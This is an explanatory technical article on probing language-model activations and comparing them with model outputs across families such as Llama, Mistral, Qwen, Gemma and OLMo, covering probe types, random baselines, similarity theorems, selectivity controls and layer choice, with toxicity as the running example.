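# Comparing What Language Models Write with What Their Activations Encode, Across Model Families

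## Outputs, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Researchers can study how a model handles a property of language, such as whether a text is insulting, by scoring the text the model generates. They can also record the numbers the network computes while producing that text, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the property from them. The two results need not agree, and how far they agree can differ between models from different developers. Toxic language, roughly text that would make people leave a discussion, has been studied most fully using both methods together. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) took both measurements on the same prompts for more than 20 models.

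### One prompt through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of similar layers that repeatedly update one vector per piece of text. A tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "The referee was a complete", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2.

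The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed in training. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this list has 4,096 entries, which is the model's width, and 32 layers update it in turn. Every layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. Attention adds a weighted mix of information from that position and the earlier ones. A feed-forward network then adds the result of a computation on that position alone. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

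h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

Here h(l) is the activation vector at one token after layer l, and a model's activations on a text are all of these vectors. Papers also call activations "internals" or "hidden states", and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. On a ten-token prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 computes 320 activation vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

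Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the vector at "The" cannot depend on the later token "referee". Only the vector at the last position can depend on the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to decide where in a 32-layer Llama-style model to look for a computation.

After the last layer L, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix W, and obtains a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities:

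p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

LN is a normalization step that rescales the vector. For the referee prompt, "disgrace" might have a probability of 0.12, "idiot" 0.08 and "professional" 0.05 (invented figures). A sampling rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the prompt, and the computation runs again for the next one. A simple rule is to always take the most probable token. Waldis and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt using nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, in their case 0.9. With a rule like that, the same prompt can produce an insult in one continuation and a compliment in the next, so one sample is a poor guide to what a model tends to write.

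A researcher can measure a model's output, either as sampled text or as the probabilities before sampling, or its activations. Measuring activations involves further choices because each token has its own vector at every layer. Waldis and colleagues averaged the vectors at each layer over all tokens of the prompt, and separately over all tokens of the continuation. This gives one vector per text and layer, whatever the text's length, but loses information about where in the text something occurred.

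### The linear probe

A linear probe predicts a property from an activation vector h by a weighted sum:

prediction = w · h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training the probe means finding the w and b that bring its predictions closest to known labels, for example by minimizing the total squared error. This training does not change the language model.

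Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, and a researcher has labelled eight texts as insulting (1) or harmless (0). She trains a probe on four of the texts and holds out the other four.

| Text | h | Label | w · h + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (2, 1) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Training | (4, 3) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Training | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.0 |
| Training | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.0 |
| Held out | (3, 2) | 1 | 1.0 |
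| Held out | (2, 2.4) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Held out | (2, 4) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Held out | (1, 1.6) | 0 | 0.2 |

The best fit to the training texts is w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0.5. The difference between the two entries of h separates the insults from the harmless texts. Neither entry is enough alone, because the insults and harmless texts alternate when ordered by either entry. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies all four training texts correctly but misses one of the held-out insults. Its score is the held-out accuracy, 75%.

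Held-out texts matter far more at real sizes, because a probe on 4,096-entry vectors has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to fit any labels, even random ones, on about that many training texts. For properties that come in degrees, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1, researchers usually replace accuracy with the correlation between predicted and actual scores. They also train a separate probe for every layer to see where the property is easiest to recover.

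A high held-out score shows only that the property is decodable from those activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, similarly argue that a claim about linear decodability only makes sense for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They give the example of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc scored only 62 to 75%. When the experimenters relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes on the same network reached 99%.

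### Model families

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training data. The families that recur in this literature are Llama (Meta), OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI), Mistral (Mistral AI), Qwen (Alibaba) and Gemma (Google). Most of their models come in pairs. The base model is trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Waldis and colleagues list 2.5 trillion tokens of text for the base model OLMo and 381,000 instructions for OLMo-Instruct. For Llama 2, the figures are 2 trillion tokens and 1.4 million instructions. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and an undisclosed set of instructions, and for Mistral both amounts are unknown.

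Models of nearly the same size can also have different numbers of layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32 layers for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B but 28 for Gemma-7B. Layer 14 is therefore the midpoint of Gemma-7B but slightly before the midpoint of the other two, so comparisons usually use relative depth. Sources also count layers differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while Meta lists 32, presumably because the paper counts the initial token vectors as a layer.

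Differences in width are harder to deal with. A probe with 4,096 weights can't be applied to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose vectors have 8,192 entries. Even when two models have the same width, nothing in training makes the 17th entry in Llama correspond to the 17th entry in Mistral. Researchers therefore train a new probe for each model and compare the probes' scores, not their weights.

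Models in the same family can also differ in design. Llama 3 is a dense network, which applies all its parameters to every token. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes its successors as mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (17 billion of 109 billion in the smaller model, Scout).

There is some evidence that family membership shows up in a model's activations. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how instruction-tuned models arrange emotions relative to one another in their activations. The closest match was between two Llama models of different sizes and generations, with a correlation of 0.919. That is only one pair in one family, and the study leaves open whether other families behave the same way. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) used 67 models and 850 documents to measure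 how far models agree in their attention to the tokens of a text. Models of the same family but different size agreed at 0.889, and models from different developers with different data agreed at 0.755. However, models that differed in the random seed of their pretraining agreed at only 0.821, so some of the apparent family difference may be chance variation between training runs.

### Why measure both

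Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* with a toy problem, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. They trained small networks on a version with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks typically placed the numbers on a circle. Some then added the two numbers' angles, as on a clock face. Others averaged the two points and classified the midpoint by the slice of the circle it fell in. This second method works poorly when the two numbers lie opposite each other, because the midpoint is then at the centre and belongs to no slice. Which method a network learned depended on details such as its width and the strength of its attention.

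A list of correct answers would not reveal the difference between the two methods. The logits, which are also outputs, partly reveal it, because with the slicing method the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The extent of the difference is disputed, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether processing counts as different depends on the level of description, so a comparison of activations has to specify that level.

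Large models are harder to reverse-engineer, but the toxicity study found a somewhat similar result in them. The base models it compared wrote about equally toxic text but differed in how strongly their upper layers encoded toxicity.

Activations can also carry information that never reaches the text. On toxic prompts, the average worst-case toxicity of outputs was 0.62 for the base models in that study and 0.33 for the instruction-tuned ones. Yet probes recovered the toxicity of the prompt more accurately from the instruction-tuned models than from the base models, which suggests that instruction tuning had not erased information about toxicity from the network.

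### Why the models are open-weight

All of this requires access to the network. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the complete weights, the tokenizer and enough code to run the model on any input. A closed model, such as ChatGPT in a browser, accepts text and returns text. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say they know of no closed model that gives outsiders its internal states. They also know of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long superseded, that gives the full probabilities over possible outputs. Asking a chatbot to state its probabilities is not a substitute, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes.

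Even outputs are hard to measure in closed systems. Hidden instructions, filters and an unknown sampling rule may affect the text, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the system produced a polite answer. Providers also change models without changing their names. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%.

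Open weights give researchers access to a model's activations, but a researcher who suspects that a difference between families comes from their training data also needs to see that data, and only a few developers release it. OLMo and Pythia are the usual choices for this work because both come with their data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Relying on open weights also limits which models researchers can study. The main comparison by Waldis and colleagues uses models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and outsiders have no direct way to check whether its findings hold for the commercial systems that most people use.

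### Three questions

A study that measures outputs and activations together can ask three things, and they need different evidence.

1. Is the property decodable from the activations? A probe with a good held-out score answers this, for one model, layer and dataset at a time.
2. Does decodability vary with behaviour? This takes several models, or several versions of one. The researcher checks whether those with higher probe scores also write, say, less toxic text. Each model now counts as a single data point, and the points run out quickly: Waldis and colleagues compare twelve models in this way, from only three families.
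3. Does the model use what is decodable? To find out, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates whether information can be decoded from a model's activations with whether the model uses it. Researchers train a probe separately, on activations from a finished model. As Belinkov points out, this training doesn't involve the model's original task, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model's own predictions draw on the same information, though 95% accuracy is easy to mistake for a discovery about how the model works.

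## Theoretical limits on what probes and outputs reveal

A high probe score does not show that a model uses a property or, without a further check, that the model learned it. An untrained network's weights are random, but its activations still depend on the input, and a probe can often recover a good deal from them. Outputs are also limited as evidence about activations, because two models can give almost the same probabilities for every next token while arranging their activations quite differently.

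### Decoding from random features

A random feature is a function of an input x with randomly chosen constants, such as cos(w · x + b) with random w and b. One random feature is nearly useless for predicting anything about x, but a weighted sum of thousands of them can approximate almost any smooth function of x. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies this classical result to probes.

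Suppose a researcher wants to decode k properties z(x) of an input from a vector f(x) of d random features. Let K be the largest size a feature can have, before scaling by 1/√d, and let R measure how complicated the properties are as functions of the input. (Formally, R bounds their norm in the space of functions that the features generate, and the properties must lie in that space.) If

d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

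then, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a matrix of probe weights W whose average squared error is at most ε:

E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

The reason is much the same as in opinion polling. Each property equals a weighted average over infinitely many random features. Any d features are a sample of these, and the squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For one property with K = 1, R = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, 1,600 features are enough. With R = 20, the formula gives 160,000, far more than the 4,096 entries in an activation vector of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The proposition gives no value of R for a property like "is insulting", so only experiments can show whether real models are wide enough for the problem to matter.

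Kutluozen and colleagues first ran a simulation in which they knew everything about the data. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small network. They then trained a linear probe to recover the two numbers from the network's activations and scored the probe by R² (unrelated to the R above), the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions explained. With an untrained network, R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. A network trained for the task did no better by this measure.

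### Three diagnostics

What did differ was how much of the activations the two numbers accounted for. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests for this.

**Reverse predictivity** runs the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the properties:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f(x) − V z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here V and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants. If one entry of a vector equals the property and 99 unrelated entries vary just as much, an ordinary probe predicts the property perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 0.01. In the simulation, reverse predictivity levelled off near 0.2 for untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for networks trained without one, although ordinary probes scored 1.000 on both.

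**Spectral concentration** measures whether the properties lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. For r independent properties, the researcher takes the top r of these directions, rescales them to equal variance, and computes the average share of their variation that a linear function of the properties explains. The measure worked less well in wide networks, where even the untrained network scored 0.71 at a width of 1,024.

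Transfer to new conditions means training the probe on one kind of input and testing it on another. In the simulation, the probe was trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out. Untrained networks did worse than trained ones at small widths but almost as well at large widths.

Low scores on these tests show only that the chosen properties do not dominate the activations, so the model may still have learned them. The activations also have to encode grammar, topic and much else, so toxicity would presumably take up a small share of them even if the model had learned a great deal about it in training. Comparing the model with an untrained copy of itself would be more useful.

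For real networks, the paper makes that comparison only on vision models. On artificial scenes containing people and animals, reverse predictivity for the figures' positions was 0.18 in the image model DINOv3-B/16 and 0.02 in its untrained copy. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. So training had clearly added something. But on two of three other image benchmarks, the trained model had better probe scores but lower reverse predictivity than its untrained copy. Within the DINOv3 family, ordinary R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 from the smallest model to the largest, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169, so the two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

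### Untrained language models

The closest language-model counterpart is in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The experimenters trained the same probe on a real model and on 100 copies with random weights, then computed

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

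On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes for positive or negative sentiment did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model. But their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only at the middle layers. A network with random weights still gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with which label even when the network is untrained. Probes for toxic text seem especially prone to this, since a list of swear words already identifies much of it.

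The trained model did better in the third experiment, in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after passing through randomized layers. The trained model's final layers scored well above that baseline. The models are small, and a thousand sentences may be too few to detect a modest effect of training on sentiment.

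Much larger untrained networks also pass on decodable information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of one of them. They used a probe at the last token of the prompt to identify the altered sentence. Before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, probe accuracy was 98.3%. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation, so it was easier to detect than most properties of ordinary text.

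### Similar outputs, different activations

It would be convenient if two models with the same outputs had to have the same activations. There is a theorem close to this, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take as their starting point. It concerns models that, like transformers, apply softmax to logits of the form f(x) · g(y). Here f(x) is the final normalized activation vector for a text x, and g(y) is the row of the unembedding matrix for a token y. Suppose two such models assign exactly the same probability to every token after every text. Suppose also that the vectors f(x) and the differences between the vectors g(y) each span the whole space, a condition called diversity. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that

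f(x) = A f′(x)

for all x, where f′ belongs to the second model. A linear probe w on the first model can then be rewritten for the second, because w · f(x) = (Aᵀw) · f′(x). Anything linearly decodable from one final layer is equally decodable from the other.

The diversity condition is easy to satisfy when the vocabulary is much larger than the width, as it is in language models. The two models need the same vocabulary and width, but their architectures can differ. Exact equality is harder to satisfy, since separately trained models never quite match.

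Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a very small KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and still have activations that are far from linearly related. Their construction places the token vectors g(y) around a circle, and the model favours the token whose vector is closest in angle to the activation f(x). A second model has the tokens in a different order around the circle, and its activations move with them. Both models have the same first choice for every input but different runners-up. Lengthening the vectors g(y) makes both models more certain of their first choice, so the runners-up get less probability and the KL divergence shrinks. In a numerical version, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other,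 never exceeded 0.001.

Something similar happened by chance when they trained image classifiers twice. In one run, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in the other they lay between those for automobiles and horses. The test losses were nearly the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This example is less extreme than the theorem because the KL divergence was about 1.1 and the activations had only two entries, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes.

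Under a stricter measure of closeness than KL divergence, similar outputs do imply similar activations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models' activations are nearly linear transformations of each other if the squared differences between their logits, averaged over inputs, are small enough. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the disagreement adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence but amounts to 13.8 on the logarithmic scale of the logits.

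KL divergence also gives a guarantee if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

This is of little use for a language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so τ can be at most 1/128,000, and the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 70 million. This matters in practice because developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one by minimizing KL divergence. In an experiment with images, a student model trained this way lost concepts that linear probes could recover from its teacher. Training on logit distance preserved them much better.

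These guarantees all concern the final layer. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) points out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to an earlier layer's activations and undo it in the next computation without changing the outputs. Picozzi also compared ten language models by measuring the distances between many pairs of texts, once from the models' output probabilities and once from their activations. The models' rankings of these distances correlated with one another at 0.88 for outputs and 0.62 for middle layers. The lower correlation for middle layers fits the theory but probably overstates the difficulty for probes. An invertible linear transformation changes the distances between activations, but an unpenalized linear probe can adapt to it and score exactly as before.

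### New combinations and failed probes

Even when a model has learned a property, a probe for it can learn a rule that only works for the combinations in the probe's training data. In an invented example, a model's activations have two entries but must encode three attributes. An insult adds (1, 0), profanity adds (0, 1) and a threat adds (−2, 0). A probe for insults is trained on every combination except those with both an insult and a threat. It can learn to report an insult whenever the first entry is above 0.5, which is correct throughout its training data but misses an insult combined with a threat, where the first entry is −1.

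| Attributes | Activation | First entry above 0.5? | Insult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | no | no |
| Insult | (1, 0) | yes | yes |
| Profanity | (0, 1) | no | no |
| Threat | (−2, 0) | no | no |
| Insult and profanity | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| Profanity and threat | (−2, 1) | no | no |
| Held out: insult and threat | (−1, 0) | no | yes |

The probe's rule classifies all six training cases correctly but gets the seventh wrong. No linear rule can classify all seven correctly, because insulting and non-insulting texts alternate along the line where the activation's second entry is 0. Each case has a different activation, however, so a lookup table could identify every insult.

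Superposition means encoding more concepts than an activation vector has entries. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that under superposition, a concept can be linearly represented, meaning that it adds a fixed direction to the activations, even when a linear probe can't read it. For a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, they estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 entries to recover the concepts and a linear one about 20,000. Typical model widths fall between these estimates, which leave out constant factors.

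In their simulations, a linear probe was 83% accurate on held-out combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of concepts that would produce a given activation, reached 97% when it was given the concepts' directions. It reached 92% when it had to learn them, but with thousands of concepts this version was less accurate than the probe. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the learned version averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification datasets and the probe 95.6%. Those datasets do not hold out combinations, so it is still unknown how often probes on real language models fail on held-out combinations.

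A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a property. The Othello probes, for example, became almost perfect once the discs were relabelled. Lee and colleagues also list properties with curved representations, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A single weighted sum cannot number the days from 1 to 7 around a circle, since the seventh is next to the first. Poor fitting can also lower the score. In the vision experiments of Kutluozen and colleagues, R² for the untrained DINOv3 rose from 0.33 to 0.66 when they tuned the penalty on large probe weights.

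### What a comparison between families can conclude

A difference in probe scores between two model families is evidence about what they learned in training only after subtracting the score each architecture gets untrained. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports such baselines for a method that looks for features in individual entries of the activations. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

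| Model | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.160 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.165 |

Training raises the probe's score in all three models. Mistral has the highest score after training, but Qwen gains the most. The paper attributes Mistral's high untrained baseline to its smaller vocabulary. Each baseline comes from a single random initialization, so the small gap between Gemma and Mistral means little. Control tasks and description length are other ways to adjust a probe's score.

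Two model families that write equally toxic text may or may not have similar activations. The theorem about equal outputs does not apply to Llama 3 and Mistral because they have different vocabularies. An average toxicity score is also a much coarser measure than a full set of probabilities. The theory is therefore compatible with the differences that Waldis and colleagues found in the upper layers of base models with similarly toxic outputs.

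The theorem is more useful for comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version when they share a vocabulary and width. If diversity holds and the best possible linear probes on their final layers differ in accuracy, the models' output probabilities must differ too, though perhaps only for tokens that neither model would ever produce.

Probe scores also apply only to the mix of attributes in the test data. If insult probes score higher on OLMo than on Llama, and the insults in the test data usually come with profanity, a researcher can conclude that the insult label is easier to decode linearly from OLMo on such texts. To claim that OLMo separates insults from profanity better, the researcher would need to test both models on combinations missing from the probes' training data.

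## Choosing probes for models of different sizes and designs

A researcher comparing toxicity probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma has to choose the type of probe, the tokens and layer to read, the number of labelled texts to use and the scoring method. Each choice can change a probe's score, and some affect it more in wide or deep models, so identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison.

### The form of the probe

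A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers. Unlike a linear probe, it can combine activations in nonlinear ways. It can therefore find properties that a linear probe misses, but it can also memorize more.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. Then they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, so that "referee" might count as a verb wherever it occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe on the random tags. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

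selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its slightly better score on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Reducing the MLP to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags.

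Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. Linear probes scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 vs. 96.6), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on knowing the word. Similarly, a toxicity probe that has memorized swear words could score higher on one model family than another because its activations preserve word identity better.

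In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) computed selectivity for 25 models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, such as tense or plural. For a word's dictionary form it was close to zero, although accuracy in the early layers was 0.8 to 1.0. This low selectivity is less of a problem than it seems, because recognizing the word "walked" nearly settles its dictionary form, so a probe can learn both the real labels and the random ones by looking up the word. On average, linear probes were more selective than MLPs for both properties.

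Random labels have other problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity may partly reflect how well the activations identify words, rather than the probe alone.

Toxicity labels usually apply to whole texts, so they need a different control. If every text occurs once and gets its own random label, a probe can't learn anything that applies to held-out texts and will score at chance. The researcher instead has to shuffle labels among examples that share the feature the probe might be using as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a chain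 of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) With toxic text, one could shuffle the labels within each topic or source website.

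A difference-of-means probe requires even less fitting than a linear one. Its weights are the average activation of the toxic texts minus that of the harmless ones. In the four-text training set used earlier to explain linear probes, the averages are (3, 2) for the insults and (2, 3) for the harmless texts, so the weights are (1, −1), the same direction that least squares found. The two methods differ when entries of the activations vary together. If the toxic texts in a dataset are also shorter, the difference of means includes whatever encodes length, while a fitted probe can learn to subtract it.

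### Contrast probes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. The researcher appends "Yes" to a statement in one copy and "No" in another, and records the activations for both. The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second penalizes uncertain outputs. If the probe outputs 0.5 for both, the loss is 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the researcher can't tell from the loss which end of the scale means agreement and needs other information, such as a few labelled statements.

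Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extend CCS to pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe, such as a sexist claim about women's leadership and its opposite. This gives four numbers per pair: s(yes) and s(no) for the safe statement, h(yes) and h(no) for the harmful one. The contradiction index is high when the probe gives both statements the same answer:

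contradiction index = s(yes) · h(yes) + s(no) · h(no)

If s(yes) = 0.85 and h(yes) = 0.88, and each "no" value is one minus the corresponding "yes" value, the index is 0.77. If s(yes) = 0.92 and h(yes) = 0.14, the index is 0.20.

A second measure, polar consistency, compares agreeing with the safe statement to rejecting the harmful one, and vice versa:

size = ½ [(s(yes) − h(no))² + (s(no) − h(yes))²]

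This measure is positive if the probe favours the same statement under both endings and negative if the favoured statement changes. Its size alone is hard to interpret, because it is zero both for a perfectly consistent probe and for one that outputs 0.5 for every input. The contradiction index distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for the first probe and 0.5 for the second.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters and found that instruction-tuned models had more stable scores. As a check, they replaced "not" in negated statements with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the scores of models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, as it should if their activations reflect the negation. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs*, a talk on the work, Agarwal describes layers that separate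 the two statements confidently, layers that show no preference, and layers that agree or disagree with both. The type can change from layer to layer, so comparing two families at one layer each could easily mislead.

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as a model's beliefs, but the loss doesn't justify that interpretation. Any feature that reverses between the "Yes" and "No" versions will minimize the loss, even if it is unrelated to belief.

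### Which tokens to read

Waldis and colleagues averaged over all tokens, and the main alternative is to probe only the last one. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared both methods while probing 16 models from seven families for the spelling of words. For a word's last letter, probes on its last token scored 0.314 above a baseline that used only simple facts about the word, while probes on the average of its tokens scored 0.177 above the baseline. For the first letter, averaging did better. An insult can come anywhere in a comment, which favours averaging, though averaging may dilute it in a long comment.

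The choice of token can also affect whether larger models seem to encode more. Acharya and colleagues probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question, and the final token of a prompt that asked about the word. Accuracy grew reliably with model size only at the end of the question. The probe for the last letter scored lower there than at the word itself in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.257 against 0.307 above the baseline), but higher in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 (0.434 against 0.344). It is unclear whether the larger models compute something extra or merely put the same information in a form that a linear probe can read.

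Tokenizers split words differently, so a word that is one token in Llama may be three in another family. Li and Subramani use the activation at each word's last token. Averaging activations over all tokens avoids the need to match tokens across models, but it gives more weight to words that split into more tokens. A rare slur could count four times in one family's average and once in another's.

### Choosing the layer

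Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best score. If they pick the best layer on the test data, the score is too high. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at every layer and the test set has 200 texts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best of 32 layers would score 76.7% on average, and the best of 80 layers 77.9%. The deeper model would look better only because more layers were tested. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller.

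The size of the reduction varies. Acharya and colleagues found a reduction of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied networks trained on brain recordings, reports an average reduction of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the network's final output when the experimenters used test data to choose the layer, but did worse when they used separate data.

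The remedy is to divide the labelled texts into three parts, one for training the probes, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score. With few texts, cross-validation can replace this fixed split. Acharya and colleagues split their words into three groups and chose the layer for each group using only the other two. They also tested 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models did not have more layers to choose from.

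Simply taking the layer with the best validation score is not the only option. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) proposes the earliest layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

One way to choose a layer is to take the earliest one that scores nearly as well as the best, such as the first to reach 0.88 when the best scores 0.90. An earlier layer is preferred because probes on middle layers generalized to new contexts better than probes on late ones. But the selected layer is sometimes too early. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), validation on the training distribution selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie detectors, and both detectors were weak or close to chance on most other evaluations. The texts used to choose the layer should therefore differ from the training texts in roughly the way that the test texts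 will.

Choosing a layer to probe also requires enough examples of the rarer class. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, used 2,560 validation responses per model to choose layers. For Qwen, only two of these responses contained an unsafe action, so the layer that scored best may have done so by luck.

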